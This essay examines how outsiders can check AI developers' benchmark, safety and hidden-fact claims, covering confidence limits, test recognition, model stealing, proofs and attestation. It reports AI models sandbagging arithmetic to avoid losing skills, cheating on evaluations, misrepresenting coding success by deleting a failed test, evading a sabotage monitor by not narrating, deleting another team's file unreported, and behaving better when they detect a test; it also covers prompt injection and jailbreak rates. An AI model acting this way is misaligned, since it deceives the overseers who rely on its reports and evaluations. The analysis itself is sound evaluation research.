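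A company can also choose which benchmarks to report. If two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, each will come out ahead on about ten, and either company could truthfully publish a table showing only the tests its model won. The best protection is to announce the list of tests before running them. Reuel and colleagues' database has a field for a link to such a plan, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks, though the field is new and few people would have known to fill it in.

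### Questions for a self-reported score

Dhar and colleagues reviewed 68 papers on how developers report test results. They recommend that companies publish the benchmark, measure of success and prompts behind each score, and give outsiders a clear way to challenge a claim, with a named team and a deadline for replying. Until companies do this, readers have to ask for the details themselves. The most useful question is whether anyone independent has run the test on new questions, because that can expose both memorized answers and a lucky choice of variant. Even a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the score would not expose either problem.

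| Question | An answer that a reader could use |
|---|---|
| Which version of the model took the test? | A dated version that customers can still select |
| What was the test setup? | The prompts, tools, memory, time limits and reasoning effort, with the code |
| How many attempts did the model get? | One per question, with the average of several complete runs |
| Who decided which answers were right? | A public scoring program, or named experts with a record of disputed answers |
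| Could the model have seen the questions? | The share found in the training data, or proof that the questions were written later and kept from the company |
| How large is the statistical error? | 80%, give or take 3.5 points, with results for each question |
| What else did the company try? | Every variant and benchmark it tested, including the disappointing ones |
| Has anyone else got the same result? | The tester's name, funding, setup and score |

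## Whether readers can check a safety claim from the published report

Most safety claims are harder to check than benchmark scores because they describe something a model didn't do, or something its developer expects it not to do, rather than something it did. Companies make three kinds of safety claim in their system cards: that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that it rarely misbehaves, and that its safeguards hold when people try to misuse it.

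| Claim | Example from a 2026 system card | Usual evidence | What a reader would need to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol below "Critical" in biology and chemistry | Scores on difficult tests, sometimes beside experts' scores | A version without safeguards, and time to get the best out of it |
| The model seldom misbehaves | Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time | Failure rates on simulated tasks | The tasks, the scoring rule, the number of independent trials, and evidence that real use is similar |
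| The safeguards hold | Claude Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that prevent certain biology and cybersecurity tasks | The share of attacks that fail | Permission to attack the product, and details of how hard the company's own attackers tried |

The 4.6% figure comes from Digital Applied's (2026) guide to Anthropic's June card, and the claim about Fable 5.1's safeguards comes from the summary of Anthropic's September card.

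Companies depend on safeguards most when they can no longer claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. OpenAI is in this position in cybersecurity, where it rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical", the highest level on its scale.

### Showing that a model can't do something

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model is "High" in biology if it could help someone with basic training create a known biological threat. It is "Critical" if, for example, it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one.

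Nobody can safely test directly whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so testers give it related tasks, such as finding the mistake in a virology experiment, and may compare it with experts. A high score is good evidence that the model has the skill, but a low score may only mean that the testers wrote poor prompts, allowed too little time or left out a tool the model needed. OpenAI checked its setup after a disappointing score on ARC-AGI-3, but it has little reason to do the same after a low score on a test of weapons skills, because that score helps to justify releasing the model.

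*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on o3, a model from April 2025. OpenAI used a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer from a list. o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so a reader would have thought that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models its recommended version, in which they had to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version had hidden this improvement, although SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation when OpenAI wrote its report. OpenAI acknowledged in the report that evaluations are "a lower bound for potential capabilities".

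Refusals also prevent ordinary users from telling what a model can do, since a model that won't explain how to attack a network may know exactly how to do it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can tell because OpenAI let it test models with their cybersecurity safeguards disabled. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network whose designers had not planted any way to break in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical problem stopped its last attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

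Astra's successes show that it can do this, but Sol's failures are weaker evidence that it can't. If Sol also had 12 attempts, with a 20% chance of success on each, it would still fail all 12 about 7% of the time.

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. For instance, models searched the internet for existing solutions or attacked systems outside the task. According to a Chinese news report, 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), the rates among five models ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Neither asking the models nor reading their reasoning revealed every case, so institute staff read through the runs before publishing a result.

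A model can also do badly on purpose. In 2024, Apollo Research found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes gave wrong answers to arithmetic questions after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove its mathematical skills.

### A checklist for reports on dangerous abilities

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological skills, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

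- the danger that the test is meant to measure
- how the testers wrote and graded it
- how they got the best out of the model
- how the model scored
- how people scored, or what else to compare the model with
- how the company interpreted the results

A report that met the whole standard would include a sample question, the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were on during the test, and the number of runs. It would also say how long staff had to interpret the results before release and describe any notable disagreements among them. If some of these details could help someone build a weapon, the company can leave them out, show them to an independent body such as the UK institute, and publish a statement from that body.

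Reed and colleagues, who all helped write STREAM, used it to score three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a test with long written answers. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

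The companies could improve a lot by copying one another. Of the 23 criteria, 16 had been met at least partly by at least one company, and 8 of those fully. None had met the other seven. No report included a sample question, not even from Anthropic's test of 33 questions on bioweapons, which readers could not look up. None fully described how the testers had got the model to perform at its best, or stated what results would have changed the company's conclusion. If a company doesn't state those results, it can decide that any scores are acceptable after seeing them.

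Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and the new model did somewhat better. Google left out scores for human experts, which made a large difference to what readers could conclude. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The comparison is rough for the virology test because the experts had taken the harder version.

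STREAM measures how well a company describes a test, so a full description of a bad test would score highly. The three reports are also old now, and Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was becoming more detailed. But the criteria are still useful for reading newer cards. For example, a reader can apply them to the version of the virology test in Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5.

### What 1,000 trials without a failure mean

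Suppose a company runs 1,000 independent trials and its model never misbehaves. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

A model that fails on 0.3% of prompts has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 independent prompts without a failure, and a model that fails more often has a lower chance. If a model is tested on 1,000 prompts and never fails, the upper limit on its failure rate is therefore about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate it would still fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. This might be tolerable for rude answers, but a company that claimed its model almost never helped to plan a murder would need much stronger evidence.

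If a model completes a large number of trials, n, without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. To show that the model fails less than once in a million uses, the company would need about three million trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. If the company wrote 50 prompts and ran each one 20 times, it would have 1,000 results, but the model might do much the same thing on every run of the same prompt. In the worst case the company has only 50 independent results, and the limit rises from 0.3% to about 6%. Readers therefore need the number of different situations as well as the total number of runs.

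Even then, the calculation applies to real use only if real use resembles the test. This is hard to judge for Fable 5's 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries. Digital Applied reports 65.2% on the same measure for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A rate that high suggests Anthropic chose situations where models are especially likely to be dishonest, such as when they have failed to finish the work. If so, the fall from 65.2% to 4.6% is good evidence of improvement, but 4.6% isn't a reliable estimate for a customer's ordinary work. The rate there could be much lower, or higher if the work makes dishonesty likely in other ways.

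*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organization Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. Some sessions came from a public collection and others from Transluce's own work. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent reported converting a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert.

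Zhang's 2% and Anthropic's 4.6% come from different models and definitions of dishonesty, so the difference between them doesn't show that either figure is wrong. People who share their sessions publicly may also give agents unusual work. But the agents in this kind of study were doing real work, which avoids one serious weakness of a staged test.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model can tell that it is being tested, it may behave better than usual, and the tests will then understate how often it misbehaves. METR raised this concern about Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6. The model may have learned from its training that testers often write about fictional companies or leave a password in plain view.

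Anthropic reported in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model sometimes said that someone seemed to be testing it. Researchers then suppressed internal patterns they associated with this recognition, and the model behaved somewhat worse on some tests. Outsiders couldn't have run that experiment because it required the model's weights.

Good results are less informative when a model recognises that it is being tested, although recognising a test doesn't prove that the model would misbehave elsewhere. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten, always behaves well in those, and behaves in the rest as it would in real use. Out of 1,000 trials without a failure, only about 100 provide evidence about real use. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million uses. If the model recognises every test, the trials provide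 no evidence about real use.

Readers need to know how often the model seemed to recognise a test, and how the company checked. Counting the times the model mentions the test in its reasoning gives only a minimum, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it.

By contrast, if a model lies to a user even after detecting that it is being tested, this bad result is, if anything, stronger evidence of a problem.

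### Whether safeguards hold

According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1's additional safeguards "prevent it from performing certain tasks" in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. If the claim is taken literally, an outsider could refute it by getting the model to perform one of those tasks. Customers can try because they have access to the product, but companies' terms generally forbid it, and a researcher who persists may lose the account.

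A more careful claim gives a rate, but readers need to know what the rate measures. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file for an agent to read. Digital Applied gives a success rate of 0.41% for such attacks on Fable 5 in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, against 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. If 0.41% is the chance that a single attempt works, and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 attempts succeeds at least once about 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, Fable 5 is much harder to attack.

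Some safeguards depend on the model behaving in a particular way. Digital Applied also describes a test in which Fable 5 tried to sabotage a computer system while another program monitored its reasoning. The monitor detected all of the sabotage when Fable 5 narrated what it was doing, but missed 9.2% when it stopped narrating. A reader who saw only the first result could wrongly conclude that the monitor always detects sabotage.

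### Who reports what

Most studies of safety reporting concentrate on catastrophe. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked at more ordinary harms. Reuel also led the audit of missing benchmark settings. This study covered 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, of which 211 were purely the work of outsiders. The researchers scored them on seven subjects:

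- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance for different groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

A source scored 0 on a subject for reporting no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation. Developers' own evaluations averaged 0.77 and outsiders' 2.64.

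The gap partly reflects how Reuel and colleagues chose their sources. A developer's report scored zero on every subject it left out. They found many of the outside studies by searching for peer-reviewed papers on a particular subject, and such a paper would rarely score zero on that subject. The comparison is therefore better evidence that developers leave a lot out than that outsiders run better tests. The researchers did not assess whether any of the tests were sound.

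A report's length is a poor guide to its coverage. Anthropic's system cards are among the longest, but its release reports averaged 0.51 across the seven subjects, below OpenAI's 0.74 and Google's 1.30. Sensitive content was the most consistently reported subject. Environmental reporting fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023, even though developers had already shown they could do it. Only about 8% of release reports covered the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and outsiders also published almost nothing about those conditions.

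Ten interviews with people from companies and nonprofits that develop models help explain this. One person at a company said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. These comments suggest possible motives, but ten interviews are too few to show how common those motives are.

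Outsiders can ask a chatbot matching questions about men and women and compare its answers, and they often do this in more detail than the developer. But they can't learn from those answers how much electricity training used or how much the people who labelled the data earned.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests with results from 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. In one of its tasks, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

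Readers can't use system cards to compare how often different companies' models cheat, because each company chooses its own tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) makes that comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. The rate was 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

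Only the large differences between models are convincing. The 95% range for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Each model's rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A model that cheated occasionally in all of them could get the same score. Customers would want to know which kind of model they had, and Gray Swan helps them tell by publishing results for each environment.

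Twenty-five scenarios are also a small sample of what people ask agents to do. Even if Gray Swan had drawn them at random from real work, a kind of task that made up 11% of that work would have a one-in-twenty chance of not appearing. If a model always cheated on that kind of task, the test would then not detect it.

Gray Swan keeps its tasks private so that developers can't train on them, and it pays for its public tests itself. It also sells private tests to AI developers. Zico Kolter, one of its founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models ranked first through fourth for cheating. None of this shows that the results are biased, but outsiders can't rerun the test without the tasks.

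*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) planted shortcuts in an existing set of programming tasks so that software could detect when an agent used one, without a person or another model having to decide what counts as cheating. Efroni published all the tasks and records of what the agents did, so anyone can check the results. But developers can now train on the tasks, so a low rate of shortcut use on them will be less convincing in future.

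Gray Swan also tests safeguards by attacking them. A single attempt broke GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against biological misuse 2.9% of the time, compared with 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, somebody who tried ten times against Astra would have about a one in four chance of succeeding at least once. But real attackers learn from their failures, and Gray Swan found that safeguards weakened under sustained pressure. An attacker who gets past the safeguards doesn't necessarily get a usable recipe for a weapon.

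Members of the public can test safeguards too. In a contest from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 157,308 attempts (2.8%) succeeded. About a quarter of the participants broke a model at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. An outsider with an ordinary account can therefore refute a claim that safeguards always work. Confirming that they almost always work takes far more attempts, by people at least as skilled as the attackers the company is worried about.

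### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results at the same time. Each company used the other's developer API with some of the outer safeguards relaxed, so it had slightly more access than a paying customer.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI found a seriously misaligned model in their joint tests, but both found faults. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly in simulated scenarios. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, such as by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy. Refusing led them to make fewer false statements, but a user might have preferred more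 answers. Such a model would look better in a report that gave only the rate of false statements than in a report that gave only the share of questions answered correctly.

A rival is a useful tester because it has the skill to find faults and little commercial reason to hide them. But the two companies knew they were about to publish results on each other's models, which might have encouraged both to soften their criticism.

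The tests also show why a claim about safeguards has to specify which attack it covers. Techzine lists o4-mini among the models that were more likely to help with misuse, while VentureBeat lists it among the reasoning models that resisted jailbreaks. Both can be right, because a model may resist an elaborate jailbreak and still comply with a plainly worded harmful request.

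## Whether hidden facts about a model can be established without its maker's word

Outsiders can test how a closed model behaves, but they can't look up how big it is, how much computing went into its training, or whether the model customers use today is the one described in the system card. They can sometimes infer these facts from the model's answers or from public records. A company can also prove a few facts about its model while keeping the weights secret.

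### Measuring a model from its output

A language model turns the text it has read into a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. It then multiplies the list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = Wv,

where v is the internal list, W is the matrix and z holds the scores. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. GPT-4's has about 100,000 tokens, for instance, while GPT-3 was 12,288 wide.

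Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this difference to find widths that OpenAI had kept secret. Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of 5. Every prompt produces five scores, which are always a multiple of W's first column plus a multiple of its second. Once an outsider has two sets of scores that aren't multiples of each other, every later set is a combination of those two. With a width of 3, it would take three sets. The outsider therefore sends random prompts until every new set is a combination of earlier ones, and counts how many sets it took. This count is the rank of the collected scores, and it equals the model's width.

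Rounding errors make the count less clear, because each new set then differs slightly from any combination of earlier ones. But the errors are tiny compared with the real differences, so the differences drop sharply once the count reaches the width. The method gave 2,047 for a Pythia model with a width of 2,048, and the correct width, 8,192, for Meta's LLaMA 65B.

OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the score of any token. Carlini and colleagues raised the scores of four tokens at a time by the same large amount, so that they appeared in the top five beside the model's original top choice. Subtracting that amount gave each token's original score relative to the top choice's.

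"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" used OpenAI's public API to find that the company's ada model was 1,024 wide, babbage 2,048 and babbage-002 1,536, at a cost of $1 or $2 each. It also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed all five numbers but asked the team not to publish the last two. A team led by Matthew Finlayson independently discovered the same weakness in the API and published an estimate of about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI's confirmation was not essential, because the method had already worked on open models, whose widths are public.

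An outsider can't calculate a model's size from its width alone, because size also depends on the number of layers. A standard Transformer has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters. For GPT-3 that is 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 174 billion, close to the published 175 billion. Width is an even poorer guide to the size of many newer models, which also contain large groups of parameters that they use for some tokens and skip for others. Carlini and colleagues also recovered the final matrix W for ada and babbage, up to a transformation that outsiders can't determine, but saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) finds that the scores can reveal a narrow layer directly beneath W.

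After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. A company can stop customers from raising scores, refuse to combine that feature with log-probabilities, or add noise to the scores. It can also disguise the model's width. Carlini and colleagues showed that adding random numbers to GPT-2 Small's internal list can make the model look 1,024 wide instead of 768. These defences protect trade secrets, but they also hinder honest researchers, who need the same probabilities to test for contamination.

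### Estimating training compute

When a company hides a model's parameter and token counts, outsiders can't use them to calculate its training compute, as was done for GPT-3, so Epoch AI often estimates it from the hardware instead. It multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the training time, and the share of that speed the chips reached in practice.

GPT-4 is the best-known case. According to a leak that the newsletter SemiAnalysis published in 2023, OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at 32% to 36% of their top speed. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second, and 95 days is about 8.2 million seconds, so the middle of those figures gives

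25,000 × (312 × 10¹²) × 0.34 × (8.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

Epoch's own estimate of GPT-4's training compute is 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, with a 90% range from 0.8 × 10²⁵ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. Even the low end is about 26 times GPT-3's compute, so the estimate is precise enough to show how quickly training compute was growing. GPT-4 was probably over the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but the range includes values below it, so the estimate can't settle that legal question.

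The training compute of newer models is harder to estimate because fewer details have leaked. Epoch labels its estimates by confidence, and the most speculative could be wrong by a factor of about 30 in either direction. Satellite images and building permits show how much computing power a data centre could hold, but not how much of it went into one training run rather than experiments or answering customers. Epoch can also estimate a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. This is the weakest method, because a company that found a better way to train would appear to have used more compute than it did.

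### Comparing a served model with a reference copy

Several companies may sell access to the same open-weight model, and a customer can't see whether a seller has substituted a cheaper version. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test for this. The tester collects one set of answers by running the published weights and another from the seller, using the same prompts and settings, then checks whether both sets could have come from the same model.

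No single answer can settle this, since a model's answers vary by chance. The tester needs a measure of how alike two answers are, such as the number of positions at which they have the same character. The difference between the models is then

D = (average similarity within the first set) + (average similarity within the second) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

For example, suppose the prompts ask for a coin flip, and the published model outputs "heads" 70% of the time while the seller's model outputs it 50% of the time. Two answers from the published model match 58% of the time, two from the seller's match 50%, and one from each match 50%. D is therefore 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. Identical models would give 0 in theory, but with a limited number of answers D will seldom be exactly 0, so the tester shuffles the labels on the answers many times to see how large a difference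 chance alone would produce.

With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected various alterations a median of 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that did not match those from the published weights. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 31 services using the published weights would produce one or two on average, so most of the 11 differences were probably real. The test doesn't show what caused them, and a seller may have stored the weights with fewer digits to save memory or made a mistake in its software, so a real difference doesn't prove dishonesty.

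Researchers have since made the comparison more sensitive. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer per prompt from the service and about 100 from the reference copy. It ranks the service's answer among the others by the probability the reference model assigns to each. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so a cluster of low ranks suggests that they differ. *DiFR* itself covers a stricter check, in which both sides use the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. The tester can then compare the two answers token by token instead of comparing averages. *TOPLOC* (2025), by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, has the service send a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with each answer, and anyone who has the weights can check that fingerprint.

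All of these methods need a trusted copy of the model, and only OpenAI has one for GPT-6.2. But outsiders can compare a closed model's current answers with its earlier ones. Someone who had saved a few thousand of GPT-4's answers in March 2023 could have used Gao and colleagues' test in June to show that the model had changed, without relying on the disputed prime-number results. The test would not have shown whether the model had got worse.

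### Cryptographic proof

With a closed model, the company has to produce the proof. It starts by publishing a commitment, which is the short result of running the model's weights through a mathematical function. Nobody can work out the weights from this result, but the company can't later substitute different weights without creating a detectable mismatch.

The company then needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend thinks they are identical. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, you will always be right, but someone bluffing would have about a one in a million chance of getting 20 rounds right. After 20 rounds, your friend is convinced that the balls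 differ but still doesn't know which one is red. A company can similarly prove that an answer came from the committed weights without showing them. Modern versions need no back-and-forth, so the company can send a file that anybody can check.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies zero-knowledge proofs to test scores. The company commits to its weights, runs the model on a public benchmark, and publishes a proof that a model with those weights achieved the stated score. A customer can later ask for a proof that an answer came from the same weights. This would solve much of the versioning problem, because "the model that scored 80%" would refer to one fixed set of weights instead of a product name.

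Until recently, this was too slow to be practical for large models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described zero-knowledge checks as thousands of times slower than running the model normally. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a much faster prototype. Anthropic built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and released the code. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token.

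Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the costs:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once per model |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, without the weights |
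| Computing per chip, compared with running the model normally | About 72 times as much, or 94 times under the heaviest load |

No company is going to spend 72 times as much on every customer's question, but proving a model's answers to a benchmark is affordable. Proving 500 answers of 1,024 tokens each would take one H100 about 78 minutes, and checking them all would take about two and a half hours. If each question needed 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the proofs would take at least 63 hours, which is still affordable for a company that spends millions on training. An auditor could also demand proofs for randomly chosen replies after the company had sent them. If the company had used a cheaper model for 1% of its replies, an auditor who sampled 300 would catch it about 95% of the time.

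The proofs are only as reliable as the software that checks them. Anthropic's team proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, and one of the two proof-checking programs is also written in Lean. But the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

Even a perfect proof would establish only that a particular set of weights produced a particular answer. It would not show whether the benchmark was well designed or what data the company trained those weights on, so a company could prove the score of a model that had memorized the benchmark. The proof identifies the weights by their commitment, not by a name such as "Claude Fable 5.2". It becomes useful for safety once an independent party has tested the model behind that commitment, because customers can then confirm that they are using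 the model that passed. They would still need to know about any filters, search tools or other software around the model.

Researchers are trying to extend such proofs to training, so that a company could prove how much compute it used or that it had filtered certain material out of the data. Existing systems are far too slow for a large training run.

### Hardware attestation

Hardware offers a less demanding kind of proof. Many current processors, and some AI chips, can measure the software loaded on them and sign the result with a key built into the chip. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organization FAR.AI, explains that this can show that nobody has tampered with the code. An auditor who knows the signature of the approved software and weights could check that the company's machines are running them.

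The auditor has to trust the chip's maker and trust that nobody has broken into the chip. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's own paper on the H100 says the chip's protection doesn't cover "Sophisticated Physical attacks". This matters more to an auditor worried about the AI company than to a hospital worried about hackers, because the company owns the machines and can open them whenever it likes. Anthropic published a design in 2025 in which a machine gets the keys it needs only if its software matches approved measurements, but described it as an early sketch. For now, noze writes, companies mostly have logs to show an auditor, and a dishonest company could edit those.

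### OpenAI's loss record

A company can also publish one of its secrets. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. He wants companies to use loss as a common measure of how capable their models are becoming.

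Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training turns it into an assistant. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words and notes the probability it gives to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in a text, then averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities.

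*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model, which OpenAI says began producing groundbreaking mathematics. At these losses, the models typically gave the correct next token probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. The test text was code from OpenAI's own software, and such code is fairly predictable text.

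Two days later METR showed that outsiders could use a short list of losses to estimate how fast OpenAI's pretraining was improving. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models OpenAI had listed. The fit excluded an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The change is surprising because loss normally falls more slowly as models grow, as it does on the curve in the GPT-4 report.

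Part of the bend could come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), worries that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction, progress before 2026 would look slower than it was and the later acceleration would look larger. OpenAI also admits that it had little test text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible.

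Even if the acceleration is real, the numbers don't show what caused it. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed an old problem and caught up quickly, which could have happened without AI speeding up the research. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is definitely right, but thinks METR should have included it, and I agree. The cause matters because progress would probably slow down again if OpenAI was only catching up, but might not if AI was speeding up its research.

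Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute in place of dates. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, that would mean OpenAI had mostly used more compute, and if they fell below it, that OpenAI had found better methods. OpenAI did publish a graph of loss against compute in 2023, though it hid the scale of the compute, and its new graph of loss against dates leaves compute out.

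Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. OpenAI's figure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the finished products improved greatly. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about half as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% range from 35% to 75%. METR's factor of 7.1 therefore doesn't measure how much faster AI as a whole is improving.

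Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but says it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss fell over time at both companies, but readers can't use the two curves to tell which company is ahead unless both measured loss on the same text in the same way.

METR's calculation also depends on OpenAI's word, because outsiders have neither the test code nor the models from before further training. The companies could remove much of that dependence by letting an outsider choose new text, measuring loss per character instead of per token, and proving that each result came from the weights identified by a published cryptographic commitment.

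## How industry dominance changes what counts as evidence

A company decides whether to publish its loss curve and whether to provide evidence for its test scores, and outsiders work with whatever it releases. University researchers also run experiments on companies' models, copy scores from companies' reports and lose many of their best students to companies' research teams. A field that relies this heavily on a few firms may come to accept weaker evidence from them than it would from anyone else.

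### Industry's share of the field

In a 2023 *Science* article, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson described industry's growing dominance of AI research. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a summary from their institute, MIT IDE, lists three ingredients of that research that industry increasingly dominates: computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went to industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% by 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Across 20 benchmarks, a company held the top score, alone or with a university, 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% from 2020 on.

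Newer figures show the same concentration. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI recorded for 2025. Companies and universities jointly produced five, and universities alone produced one. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 models and released it as open source for only four.

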